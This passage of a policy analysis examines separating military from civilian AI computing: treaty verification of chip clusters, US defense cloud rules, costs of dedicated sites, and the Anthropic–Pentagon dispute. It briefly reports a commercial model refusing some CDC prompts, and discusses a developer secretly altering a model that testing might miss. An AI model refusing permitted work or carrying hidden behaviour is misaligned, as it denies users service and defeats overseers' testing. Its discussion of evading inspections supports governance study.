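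To enforce these limits, the draft would give each state 120 days to move every group of more than 16 AI chips into declared facilities. The draft measures chips against Nvidia's H100, and 16 of those cost about $500,000 in 2025. A secret training run on 16 H100s would take about two years to reach the banned level.

The draft has no exemption for armed forces. A technical body could give special permission for work it considers safe, and the draft's examples are safety tests, self-driving cars and medical technology. The draft allows different inspections at sites that are sensitive for national security, with more automated checks and less physical access for foreign inspectors. Scher and colleagues expect armies and intelligence agencies to prefer no monitoring. They also note that some military data centers exceed the 16-chip limit without doing any AI work. They would still want evidence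 that these centers aren't doing AI work, and the draft requires operators to switch off any AI chips that the technical body can't adequately check.

The voting rules weaken this requirement. The draft allows challenge inspections, which are visits to suspected sites at 24 hours' notice, only if every member of an executive council agrees. The council would begin with two members, the United States and China, and each could also veto the technical body's decisions. Either country could therefore block a challenge inspection of its own bases. Doing so would look suspicious, but other countries would not have that option.

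In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues assume that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that a treaty might have to cover it. They conclude that a few years of serious effort could make rules on data center computing verifiable, even for these users. They are much less hopeful about weapons that carry their own AI, because inspecting a weapon closely enough to check its AI would probably reveal other secrets about it. So they see a bigger difference between data centers and weapons than between civilian and military data centers.

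*Verifying International Agreements on AI* decides what to monitor by size, covering work that uses thousands of advanced chips for several months. It also mentions a possible limit on frontier models specialized for military purposes. States might enforce this limit by restricting weapons data in training, and a military purpose would then be a reason for more scrutiny. The paper cautions that small models, which would fall outside its scope, may often be enough for narrow military tasks.

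### How much an exempt site could train

The amount of computing in a training run is simple to estimate:

training compute = number of chips × operations per second × utilization × time in seconds

Suppose an exempt military site has 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second, and runs them at 40% of their maximum speed for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. It would perform about 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations, roughly 350 times the level at which the draft treaty bans training. The site would pass that level in about seven hours.

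The exempt site could also match the training runs of actual AI developers. Scher and colleagues put DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that was near the frontier in 2025, at about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. The site could do more than 80 times as much in its 100 days. If runs like DeepSeek's have since doubled in size every six months, the pace the UN board reported for frontier training, each would now take about 6 × 10²⁵ operations, and the site could complete five of them. The commercial run on the imagined campus would be larger, at 1.6 × 10²⁷ operations.

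Even the ministry's 25,000 chips could reach the banned level in 28 hours. In the earlier example, the ministry used them for four days to fine-tune a small model that helps vehicle mechanics find faults. At the same speed and utilization, that job would take about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations, which is 35 times the draft's limit for further training. The ministry would need special permission, which either the United States or China could veto. A limit this low would apply to a lot of harmless military work.

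The same equation shows how many chips an army could keep private without being able to exceed a given limit. The figures below assume the same speed and utilization as before.

| Limit on a training run | Private chips allowed, if a run could last 100 days | Private chips allowed, if a run could last a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10²⁴ operations | About 290 | About 80 |
| 10²⁵ operations | About 2,900 | About 790 |
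| 10²⁶ operations | About 29,000 | About 7,900 |

The ministry's 25,000 chips would fit only under the highest of these limits, and only if no run lasted longer than about 116 days. A rival could not check a run's length, because it would not know when a private run had started. The rival would be safer assuming that a run could last a year.

The allowance would also have to shrink over time. The computing needed to train a model of a given ability has fallen by about two-thirds each year as researchers have found better methods. If that continued, an allowance of 7,900 chips would have to fall to about 880 after two years to give the same protection. Scher and colleagues would try to slow this trend by restricting research into better training methods, but that restriction would also need verifying at military laboratories. Chips get faster too, so the agreement would need to limit their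 combined speed instead of their number.

An army could also divide a training run among several exempt sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each might train a large model together, and that inspectors may therefore have to monitor fairly small data centers. As a deliberately pessimistic starting point, Harack and colleagues assume that dividing training this way will lose little efficiency. If that is correct, the allowance would have to apply to all of a country's private military chips combined.

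### Keeping AI chips away from other secrets

Supporters of monitoring also want some separation, but they want it so that inspectors can visit data centers without seeing military secrets. Harack and colleagues advise states to keep AI data centers away from advanced weapons and the factories that make them, and to start now, because moving the chips later could be slow and expensive.

Under the draft treaty, states should also avoid putting AI chips in the same facilities as unrelated computers. Scher and colleagues compare this to START I, the 1991 nuclear arms treaty, which they say kept long-range missiles away from space-launch sites to make monitoring easier. They don't insist on separation, because they think moving everything might be more trouble than inspecting buildings that hold both AI chips and other kinds, which are common today.

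These rules would divide the imagined campus differently from the proposals to protect civilians. The ministry might have to move its ordinary storage servers elsewhere, because they would complicate the inspectors' work, but its AI chips could stay beside the company's as long as inspectors could check both. A lawyer worried about civilian casualties would object to that arrangement.

The two aims also conflict over where the ministry's AI chips should go if they leave. Moving them to an army base might help keep military targets away from civilians, but a base is a bad place for foreign inspectors to visit. Carroll noted that American classified data centers are typically on bases. The ministry could meet both aims with a site that held only AI chips and was far from civilians and weapons, but it would have to build and guard that site separately.

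Scher and his co-authors considered requiring AI clusters to be far from cities but decided against it. They think that if a state broke the agreement, others could probably shut down its data centers without much harm to people nearby. This is optimistic, because their treaty would permit attacks on AI hardware as a last resort.

### Why states might refuse

The main objection to monitoring military clusters is that governments won't allow it, because inspections could reveal military secrets. Harack and colleagues give the example of Saddam Hussein, who obstructed UN weapons inspectors in Iraq partly because he feared they would expose the security services protecting his regime. A government may therefore resist inspections for reasons unrelated to the weapons the inspectors are looking for.

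Some details of the draft treaty would make this fear worse. Every 90 days, each state would have to update a register of the location, type and number of its AI chips in declared facilities. The technical body would have to pass everything it learned, unfiltered, to the United States and China. Whatever inspectors learned at an American base would reach Beijing, and an enemy could use the register as a list of targets.

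*Verifying International Agreements on AI* replies that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, despite a similar risk. This is good evidence that rivals will sometimes reveal the locations of important military sites, but weaker evidence that they would let each other check what a military computer is doing, since checking could reveal their plans as well as their strength.

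Researchers disagree about whether insiders would expose secret military AI projects. The draft treaty would offer asylum to people who reported secret AI projects, and Scher and colleagues hope this would help with those inside military facilities, where foreign spies may learn little. Harack and colleagues doubt that such programs would work for armies, because a government can choose loyal staff, hide the project from everyone else and threaten the families of those who might talk. Their doubts seem reasonable for a small project, but a cluster of 100,000 chips would need many more people to build and run it, and keeping them all quiet would be harder.

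### Possible compromises

One compromise is to exempt a few military sites or jobs at first and reduce the number later. Harack and colleagues suggest this as a way to introduce an agreement gradually. They note that even the requests for exemptions would indicate how much of a state's computing went to military AI. But a quota of sites would be dangerous if each site could be any size, because one site with 100,000 chips would be enough to defeat the limits on training.

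The parties could instead cap the number of chips at closed military sites and leave the work there private. Armies would probably find this the easiest rule to accept, but it works only if the cap is too low for a banned training run. If the parties banned runs above 10²⁶ operations, an army could have several thousand private chips, which might be enough for much of its routine work. If they banned runs above 10²⁴, it could have only about 80, and no major military power is likely to agree to that. An agreement with a stricter training limit therefore depends more on monitoring inside military data centers.

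A size limit also has to come with restrictions on what enters the site. An army with a few thousand private chips could bring in the weights of a frontier model and fine-tune it for hacking, using far less computing than the original training took. A rival that feared only the training of new frontier models might accept this, but one that also feared military uses of existing models would not.

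Delayed inspection would help a military whose secrets lose value with time. A state could record the location and contents of its sensitive sites in an encrypted form that it could not later alter, and reveal them after an agreed period. But the delay would also let a cheating state finish a forbidden training run before anyone found out, so delayed inspection suits clusters used for storage and routine analysis better than those used for training.

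Different inspection rules could reveal less without exempting any cluster. A 1987 missile treaty let inspectors weigh and scan vehicles leaving certain former missile factories but not enter the vehicles or the buildings. Scher and colleagues think watching a data center from its perimeter would give some clues, but probably not enough to rule out forbidden training. They expect inspectors to need some combination of cameras, visits and checks built into the chips.

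Harack and colleagues propose a way to monitor military chips without knowing where they are. The two states would inspect the chips together, seal them inside a standard shipping container and install equipment that reports tampering or forbidden work. The army could then take the container anywhere and send the reports through its own network to hide the container's location. If the reports stopped, the army might have to bring the container back for another inspection.

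They call the idea highly speculative and identify several problems. A rival might set off an electromagnetic pulse or a small earthquake and locate the container from when its sensors reacted. Less sensitive instruments and better shielding could make this harder. Repairs would be slow because the army could not open the container without inspectors present. Some armies might also refuse to let even a sealed system record their work in detail.

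In a simpler version, the army would use the hidden containers only to run finished models and would do all major AI training and development at large sites with known locations. If a state started to break the agreement, its rival could attack the development sites, but the state would probably keep many of its hidden chips for use in war. The rival would have less to gain from a surprise attack because the attack could not destroy all of the army's AI.

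This version assumes that running a model can't change the balance of power much. Scher and colleagues made a similar assumption about the models of August 2025, which they thought were not obviously good enough at AI research to bring superintelligence much closer. AI now does a growing share of the research at leading companies, so the assumption has weakened. A large private cluster could speed up an army's AI research without training a model, and a rival that worried about this would want to limit or inspect military inference too.

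## Can shared commercial clouds be divided?

A cloud company would have to divide its customers cleanly to move the ministry's 50 megawatts off the imagined campus. American companies have sold divided clouds to the US government since 2011. Judging by the published rules and contracts, these clouds keep government information away from the public more reliably than they keep military work separate from civilian work.

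### The Defense Department's impact levels

The US Defense Department sorts its cloud work into "impact levels" according to how sensitive the information is and how much harm its loss would do. The Defense Information Systems Agency's *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025) sets out the rules. Some levels require only logical separation, in which software keeps customers apart on hardware they may share. Others require physical separation, in which customers use different hardware.

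| Level | Information | Who else may use the service | Separation from the public |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | Public or low-sensitivity | Anyone | Logical |
| 4 | Controlled but unclassified, including some data that directly supports military operations | Governments and their contractors, and sometimes other companies | Logical |
| 5 | More sensitive unclassified data, including unclassified national security systems | Federal agencies and contractors working for them | Physical, although the guide is inconsistent |
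| 6 | Classified up to Secret | Federal agencies and contractors working for them | Physical, in a facility approved for classified work |

At level 4, the company must show that one customer can't reach another's data through hardware they share, and it must watch for attempts to do so. These controls protect against hacking but don't protect against bombing.

The guide's detailed rules for level 5 require physical separation from everyone outside the federal government, including state and local agencies. Microsoft repeats this requirement in its documentation. But the introduction to the same rules allows logical separation from other unclassified cloud infrastructure at levels 2, 4 and 5. DISA noted in January 2025 that the level 5 section was under review in coordination with the National Security Agency.

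Even under the stricter reading, a level 5 rack could stand in the same hall as a bank's rack and use the same power supply and cooling. DISA defines infrastructure as the servers, the storage, the network that connects them and the systems the company uses to manage them, and below level 6 it doesn't include the room.

The rules also don't require physical separation between military and civilian agencies. At levels 5 and 6, logical separation is enough between the Defense Department and the rest of the federal government, so one server could run jobs for both the Navy and a civilian agency. This makes sense for protecting information from outsiders, but it doesn't address the legal concern that an enemy should be able to attack the Navy's computing without also hitting the civilian agency's.

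Much military work falls under these looser rules. Fortune (2026) reports that service members can use special versions of ChatGPT and Grok at level 5. It also notes that the vast majority of military work is unclassified and consists largely of routine paperwork in fields such as personnel, logistics and contracting. A separation agreement that covered only classified work would not require any of this work to move.

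### What counts as military premises

The rule that military data must stay in the United States or on Defense Department premises also requires companies to give the department a list of every place where its data could be stored, and to keep the list up to date. The US government therefore already has much of what it would need to declare where its military data is, although a list of storage sites wouldn't necessarily show where each job runs.

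"Premises" also has a broad meaning that includes commercial space the department leases and controls. DISA treats some equipment in a company's own data center as "virtually on-premises" if it serves only the department or its approved community and meets conditions on networks, management and access. The equipment must be in a protected space, which can be a cage or even a locked cabinet with closed sides. An inspector inside the building could easily find such a cabinet, but an enemy looking at the roof could not.

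DISA approves cloud services rather than buildings, although assessors check physical security at the company's data centers as part of the review. A rival with the public facts about an approved service would still need to find out which buildings it used.

### Cloud regions for government customers

A cloud region is a group of data centers that a company runs as a unit. Amazon opened its first GovCloud region, for sensitive but unclassified government work, in 2011. It added a top-secret region in 2014 and a secret one in 2017, and now has two regions of each kind. *Amazon Invests $50 Billion in AI Infrastructure for US Agencies* (heise online) describes all three kinds as physically and logically separate from Amazon's commercial cloud. The top-secret regions are also air-gapped.

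Konkel (2026), in *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry’s classified workloads*, reported that Amazon launched a cloud for defense contractors' classified workloads in June 2026. CoreWeave, a newer company that rents chips to the largest AI developers, also plans to run its AI cloud inside sealed, government-accredited facilities for intelligence and defense agencies. Constantin (2026), in *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies*, reports that the defense contractor Leidos will handle the accreditation and secure design.

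The Defense Department buys much of this through the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability contract. In December 2022 it awarded the contract, worth up to $9 billion, to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle for unclassified, secret and top-secret work (Copp and O'Brien, 2022). By July 2025 it had placed orders worth about $1.7 billion, according to Defense-Aerospace's *Pentagon Expands JWCC Next to Include Nontraditional Cloud and AI Vendors* (2025).

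One contract can therefore pay for one job on a server shared with the public and another on an air-gapped server. The orders the Navy announced under this contract in June 2026 include private infrastructure and dedicated connections, according to DVIDS's *Department of the Navy announces cloud computing task orders* (2026).

A successor contract will lengthen the list of sites. FedOps reproduces a notice for a "Unified Cloud Marketplace" that would offer any approved provider's services, with the large companies under a separate contract. Buying from more companies makes the department less dependent on any one of them, but a separation agreement would then have to cover all their data centers.

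Amazon's modular data centers offer physical separation on a much smaller scale. Each is an enclosed unit with its own cooling and internal network, and the department can add more units as needed (AWS, 2023). Each unit needs outside power, and some of the equipment customers can install in it also needs a network connection, according to Data Center Dynamics. Amazon manages the units and supports them from its two GovCloud regions. They suit storage and inference at a remote base, but a few racks in a container can't replace a large training cluster.

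### What stays shared

Moving military work to different hardware removes some, but not all, of its connections to the civilian cloud. The table covers the department's current arrangements.

| Arrangement | What military and civilian users may still share |
| --- | --- |
| Levels 2 and 4 on a commercial cloud | Everything: servers, network routes, power, company staff, software, chip supply and spare capacity |
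| Level 5, including much government cloud work | The building and its power, outside cables, company staff, software and chip supply; spare capacity only with other federal users |
| Secret and top-secret regions | The company, software, chip supply, and possibly the electricity grid and long-distance cables; spare capacity only with other federal users |
| Modular data centers | Amazon's management and software, chip supply, local power and any outside network link |

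The software is similar even at level 6. DISA expects the infrastructure there to be an exact or close copy of the company's commercial service. This lets the military use the company's commercial improvements, but a flaw in the commercial software is likely to be in the military copy too.

Under the Department of Defense's *Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability Performance Work Statement* (2023), the contractor provides the staff, equipment and facilities, and the government does not supervise the staff. At levels 4 and 5, DISA examines how the systems that run a service connect to the company's corporate network, but sets no specific requirement for those connections.

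Network routes are easier to divide. Before approving a service at level 4 or 5, DISA considers whether the military can reach it by a private connection and whether it would keep working if the department disconnected from the internet during a conflict. Military and civilian traffic might still travel through the same physical cables, and an attacker who cut shared cables would interrupt both.

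The department can remain dependent on a supplier even when its systems are air-gapped or housed in a separate building. Anthropic's models were the first frontier models on the department's classified networks, and in February 2026 the government designated the company a supply chain risk after a dispute over how the military could use them. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported that the department's technology chief, Emil Michael, said in September that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other suppliers. Toh and Mullins (2026), in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, attribute such dependence to decades of privatization in military technology.

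South Korea's defense ministry runs its main data center itself, which keeps the cloud company's staff and commercial interests out of the site. In the American secret regions, the company remains involved, but the military gets access to its latest services.

### How much AI computing the government sites have

The largest commercial campuses are now about as big as the imagined one. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts the New Carlisle site, which Amazon built for Anthropic, at about 1,037 megawatts in November 2026, counting only the power available to computing equipment. Colossus 2, in Tennessee, has about 946 megawatts, and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, has about 824. Epoch AI, a research group, tracks sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing, so it may have missed a larger one.

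Amazon's plans for government customers are similar in total size. It intends to spend up to $50 billion on nearly 1.3 gigawatts of AI and supercomputing capacity across its GovCloud, secret and top-secret regions, with construction starting in 2026. If it divided this capacity equally among its six regions, each would get about 217 megawatts, around a fifth of New Carlisle's current capacity. At the imagined campus's rate of 2 kilowatts per chip, that would power about 108,000 chips, more than four times as many as the ministry rents.

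Not all of the 1.3 gigawatts would be for military use. Amazon has more than 11,000 government agencies as customers, and it mentions drug discovery and energy research among the intended uses. It gives no breakdown by region or agency.

Commercial sites are also growing quickly, with the record for power at a single site doubling about every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. If that continued for two more years, the largest site would have about 5.5 gigawatts, more than four times Amazon's whole government plan. Dedicated sites could still be big enough for storage, inference and fine-tuning, but they would fall well behind commercial sites for training frontier models.

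Some AI computing is already on military property. In July 2026 the Naval Postgraduate School launched an Nvidia supercomputer for research on weather, oceans and cybersecurity (Edwards, 2026, *NPS Unveils NVIDIA-Built AI Supercomputer*). This is evidence that a military institution can run recent AI hardware itself, but one school's research machine is little evidence of what a whole department needs.

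There appears to be no public figure for how many AI chips are now in the four companies' secret and top-secret regions, or for what share of their commercial chips runs military jobs. These are the most important missing figures because without them, outsiders can't tell how much military AI computing has already moved off shared hardware and how much remains on it.

### What full physical separation would cost

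The cost of dividing a shared cloud depends heavily on which workloads move. One official figure suggests that inference on the top-secret network needs little hardware. Cameron Stanley, the Defense Department's AI chief, said in a court statement that users of Maven, a targeting and intelligence system, process nearly two billion tokens a day on that network, or about 1.5 billion words (Terrill, *The unlikely role of Operation Epic Fury*, 2026).

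A model performs roughly two operations per weight for each token. If the model had a trillion weights and used all of them every time, which is a cautious assumption because many models use only a fraction, the daily work would be:

2 × 10⁹ tokens × 2 × 10¹² operations = 4 × 10²¹ operations

A chip capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second, running at 10% of its maximum speed, performs about 8.6 × 10¹⁸ operations a day. About 460 such chips could handle the load if it arrived evenly, and 4,600 could handle peaks of ten times the average. This estimate covers only one system on one network, and use may grow fast as the military adopts AI agents. Still, 4,600 is less than a fifth of the chips the ministry rents on the imagined campus.

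Two published figures give a rough price for a dedicated site. Amazon's government plan works out at about $38 billion per gigawatt. Tech Jack Solutions reports that Epoch AI estimates $35 billion for 1.1 gigawatts at New Carlisle, or about $32 billion per gigawatt. Amazon's higher figure might reflect the cost of security, but the two totals may not cover the same items. They imply $64,000 to $77,000 per chip, including its share of the building and equipment.

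At those prices, chips for Maven's top-secret load would cost about $30 million to $35 million without a reserve, or $300 million to $350 million with the larger reserve. The ministry's 25,000 chips would cost far more, and the price would rise with the number it kept for emergencies.

| Size of the ministry's own site | Chips | Power | Cost of building it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Enough for normal use | 25,000 | 50 megawatts | $1.6–1.9 billion |
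| Twice normal use | 50,000 | 100 megawatts | $3.2–3.8 billion |
| Four times normal use | 100,000 | 200 megawatts | $6.4–7.7 billion |

The smallest site would cost about as much as everything the US Defense Department ordered under its joint cloud contract in the first two and a half years. The largest matches the earlier example of a ministry that borrows 75,000 commercial chips in a crisis. If the ministry bought those chips instead, they would account for $4.8 billion to $5.8 billion of the total and might sit idle for most of their useful lives. The earlier $3 billion estimate was lower because it left out the building and its power supply.

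Only part of this money would be wasted. If the ministry left the campus, the company could rent the 25,000 chips the ministry had used to someone else, because demand for AI chips is high. The world would then have 25,000 more chips in use, and the loss would be the idle reserve and any extra cost of building and guarding a small site. The Defense Department can already reduce this loss a little by sharing spare capacity with other federal agencies at levels 5 and 6.

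The size of a sensible reserve is the weakest part of the estimate. No public data show how much American military demand for AI chips varies. In 2023, one Israeli intelligence system had 30 times its usual number of users, which suggests that doubling might not be enough for a country at war. But a ministry could suspend less urgent jobs, or buy chips only for the work it can't postpone.

Training a separate frontier model would cost much more than any of these. A site to match New Carlisle would cost around $35 billion. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, so a ministry that matched the leader today could have half the leader's capacity by next summer.

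Separation can also slow people's work. One US official with access to GenAI.mil, the Defense Department's own AI platform, told Vincent that 20 minutes with a commercial model at home produced as much work as four hours on government systems. The official couldn't connect the platform to other programs or build agents with it. This is one anonymous person's estimate, but more chips wouldn't fix the problem, because the limits come from the software and the rules for using it.

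### Commercial data centers on military bases

The US government is inviting commercial AI data centers onto military land while it builds more separate regions. In October 2025 the Air Force asked companies for proposals to lease land at five bases in Arizona, California, Georgia, New Jersey and Tennessee. The companies would own and run the data centers, which would mainly serve commercial customers, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Frequently Asked Questions*. The Air Force would receive payment but does not promise to use the data centers.

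Each project has to reach at least 100 megawatts in a reasonable time. If all five bases hosted a project of the minimum size, the total would be 500 megawatts, ten times the imagined ministry's lease. In satellite images, such a site could easily look like a military data center.

The Air Force says it will try to move the base fence so that workers can reach the data center without passing through base security. This would help a foreign inspector too, but it wouldn't put much distance between the civilian servers and the base. If a developer builds its own power source, the Air Force requires the first chance to obtain that power during a grid outage. The data center might remain civilian while its generators supported a military base, and an enemy could argue that those generators were a lawful target.

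A lease like this goes against both reasons for separation, because it puts civilian property closer to a likely target and AI chips near military secrets that inspectors shouldn't see. The obvious explanation for such leases is that bases have unused land and the government wants data centers built quickly.

Training on classified data would also bring the companies' work closer to the military's. In March 2026 the Defense Department was discussing plans to let companies train military versions of their models on material such as surveillance reports, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*. Until then, models on classified networks could be used to analyze such material but could not be trained on it.

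The training would happen in accredited data centers, using a copy of the company's model. The department would still own the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with a security clearance. The department planned to test the approach first with unclassified data, such as commercial satellite images.

This would move more AI computing to separate sites, since the classified training couldn't run on an ordinary commercial cluster. But the starting model would still be trained on one. In his court statement, Stanley linked the department's work to Grok, which its developer, xAI, trains at commercial data centers near Memphis. He supported the government's effort to dismiss a lawsuit against a power plant serving those data centers, arguing that the department's ability to carry out its national security mission would suffer if xAI couldn't keep improving Grok.

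An enemy could quote that argument to justify attacking the commercial site, particularly if xAI were still updating the military's version. The US government made the argument to keep a power plant open, not to classify a data center under the law of war. But a training campus is harder to call purely civilian after the Defense Department has told a court that the department's military mission depends on it.

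### What exists and what a government could buy

The US military already uses software-separated accounts, government-only servers, and facilities reserved for classified work. It can also put modular data centers on its own bases. But it doesn't appear to have a rule that keeps all military work, classified or not, out of buildings that serve civilians.

The US Defense Department could buy separate computing capacity. The chips for today's reported top-secret inference would be cheap by its standards, and a site for serious fine-tuning would cost a few billion dollars, depending on how much reserve capacity it included. Moving the large volume of unclassified storage and office work might be slower and more disruptive, and no published figure gives its size. The military could also replace the cloud companies with its own staff, as South Korea has done at its main data center, but it would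 then get new services more slowly. Only a separate frontier training program would be expensive even for the United States.

A few disclosures would make these estimates much firmer. The most useful would be the number of AI chips in each government region and the military's share of them, followed by military users' average and peak demand. DISA could say whether its revised level 5 rules require separate hardware, and the cloud companies could say which government regions share buildings, substations or management systems with commercial ones. The Defense Department already requires its suppliers to list where they could store its data, so it could publish how many of these sites also serve civilians without revealing their locations.

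## Does separating the buildings separate the models?

A ministry that moved its 50 megawatts of computing off the imagined campus would probably keep using the model that the company trains there. The ministry's own building would then hold a copy of the civilian weights, possibly modified.

### From the training cluster to a classified network

The best public description of how a model gets from one place to the other is in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had sued the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, in March 2026. The technical facts in the order were largely undisputed.

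Anthropic makes versions of its models, called Claude Gov, for national security customers. It trains them to handle classified material, which the ordinary versions may refuse to work with, according to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026). Other suppliers seem to do something similar, since Vincent reports that the department has begun deploying "military-tuned" frontier models. A model's training affects its behavior wherever it runs. In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial Claude, which refused some of its prompts until Anthropic and its partners found a solution.

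Anthropic gives the finished model to the department or one of its contractors. Cloud companies and the department then test it with prompts that imitate real tasks. Anthropic doesn't supervise these tests, but it responds to the department's feedback.

Once the model is in use, Anthropic can't read the prompts, change the weights or shut the model down. Claude Gov includes a safeguard that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the safeguard can't block anything. The deployed model also doesn't change by itself. To improve it, Anthropic has to train a new model, which the department tests before replacing the old one.

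The table adds fine-tuning on classified data, which the department was still only planning in March 2026.

| Stage | Where it happens | If an enemy destroys the training site |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training the commercial model | The company's cluster | Stops until the company finds other chips |
| Making the government version | Probably the company's cluster | Stops until the company finds other chips |
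| Testing a delivered copy | Government and cloud company systems | Continues |
| Daily use | The classified network | Continues |
| Fine-tuning on classified data | An accredited data center | Continues |
| Training the next version | The company's cluster | Stops until the company finds other chips |

### What an attacker could stop

Suppose the company delivers a model to the ministry on day 101 and starts training the next one. On day 150 an enemy destroys the campus. The ministry's target-selection software keeps working, because it runs on a copy of the model at the ministry's own site. If the enemy destroyed that site too, the ministry could load a backup copy onto chips somewhere else.

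The attack would stop the next version. If the company releases a model every four months and needs a year to replace the campus, the ministry would miss three versions. It could narrow the gap by fine-tuning its copy on its own chips or by buying from a competitor. The company might lose only part of the unfinished run if it had recently saved the partly trained weights at another site.

An attack on the training site would therefore have little effect on next week's fighting, but it could matter in a long war or a race for superintelligence. A ministry can separate the running of models almost completely, since it needs only the model file and enough chips, but to separate training as fully it would have to build its own training program.

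### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic's rules for the department were looser than its public ones. They allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations but prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". Anthropic couldn't see or control how the department used its copies, so these limits existed only in the contract.

In fall 2025 the two sides began negotiating over Claude's use on GenAI.mil, and the department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing law did not account for what AI could do with surveillance of Americans.

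On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the department's terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei answered publicly that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" accept the terms. On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave departments like Defense six months to phase it out. Hegseth wrote that his department must have "full, unrestricted access to Anthropic's models for every LAWFUL purpose".

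Hegseth formalized the designation on March 3. A memo by Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, argued that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during an operation. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. Press reports connected this to the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Amodei had told the department that the company didn't object to that use.

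The department kept using Claude for about seven months after the announcement. In early March, Claude was the only AI system in the Pentagon's classified cloud, according to a Bloomberg report cited in The Decoder's *Anthropic officially deemed supply chain risk, CEO Amodei announces legal challenge*. Maven used Claude to sort and analyze information, and press reports say the military used it to identify targets in the war with Iran. These reports don't show how much difference Claude made. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges did not want to manage how the department obtained "vital AI technology during an active military conflict".

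By June the department was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements for Claude, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). On October 5 the BBC reported that the department had stopped using Claude. The Korean news site iNews24, citing the BBC, reported that the department had planned to stop by the end of August but took longer because several systems used Claude.

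An army that lost its supplier's training site might take similarly long to change models, though it could keep using its old copies in the meantime. The episode is only a partial test of how long a copy stays useful without its developer, because Hegseth had ordered Anthropic to keep providing its services during the transition.

### Why two courts disagreed

On August 27 the California district court set aside the designation made under one law. It ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, and that Anthropic had no back door into models already in use. On September 25 the Washington appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a broader law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government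 can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

The appeals judges accepted that Anthropic might have good intentions but held that the broader law didn't require a bad motive. They answered Anthropic's point about back doors by noting that the company shapes Claude's behavior when it trains each new version. They wrote that the department can't use systems that "remain trapped in amber".

The two rulings conflict less about the technology than their results suggest. The California court was describing a delivered copy, which Anthropic can't touch, while the appeals judges were concerned about the next version, which Anthropic controls until delivery. The government's lawyers had also shifted their focus to the next version. They stopped relying on the claim of a back door and argued that Anthropic could secretly alter a model before delivering it.

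The department's main protection against that is its own testing. Testers who compare a new model with the old one would probably notice a broad change in behavior but might miss one that appears only in rare circumstances. The California court noted that the government's record did not explain why testing would be insufficient.

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the decision gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in November. Parts of the government have also wanted Anthropic's newer models. News reports in April said the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, had started using one called Mythos.

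### Microsoft and Unit 8200

A company has much more control over a customer's work when it runs in the company's own data centers. On August 6, 2025, The Guardian reported that Israel's signals intelligence unit, Unit 8200, had stored with Microsoft phone calls collected through mass surveillance. Microsoft (2025) responded that its standard terms prohibit storing such data, and hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate. In September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had "ceased and disabled a set of services" to a unit of Israel's defense ministry (Smith, in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*).

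Anthropic had no such switch for a copy of Claude on a classified network, and Microsoft's switch had limits too. Microsoft began its formal review only after journalists published the allegations, although the calls were reportedly in one of its own data centers. The unit appears to have moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the article, weeks before Microsoft acted. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to use Amazon's cloud instead, according to a Guardian report reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

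Moving a ministry to its own site would therefore protect civilians near the old one but make the company's terms harder to enforce. The company would lose its ability to cut off service and its main source of information about what the ministry was doing.

### Training a military model from scratch

A ministry could avoid using civilian weights by training its own model. It could do this quickly if it accepted an older standard of performance. At the speed and utilization assumed earlier, the ministry's 25,000 chips could match the training compute of DeepSeek-R1 in about five days. Matching the commercial run on the imagined campus would take them 1,900 days, more than five years. A site that could do it in 100 days would cost $30 billion to $37 billion, not including researchers, data and failed experiments.

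The ministry's training program could also worry a rival more than the old arrangement did, because there would now be two large training projects, and the one run by the army would be closed to outsiders.

An inspector could check whether the military and civilian models share an origin by comparing their weights. A fine-tuned copy's weights are usually numerically close to the original's, whereas the weights of two models trained separately from random starting points are not. Neither the company nor the ministry would want to show its weights to a rival, so the comparison would have to run on a machine that everyone trusted and that reported only whether the weights were close.

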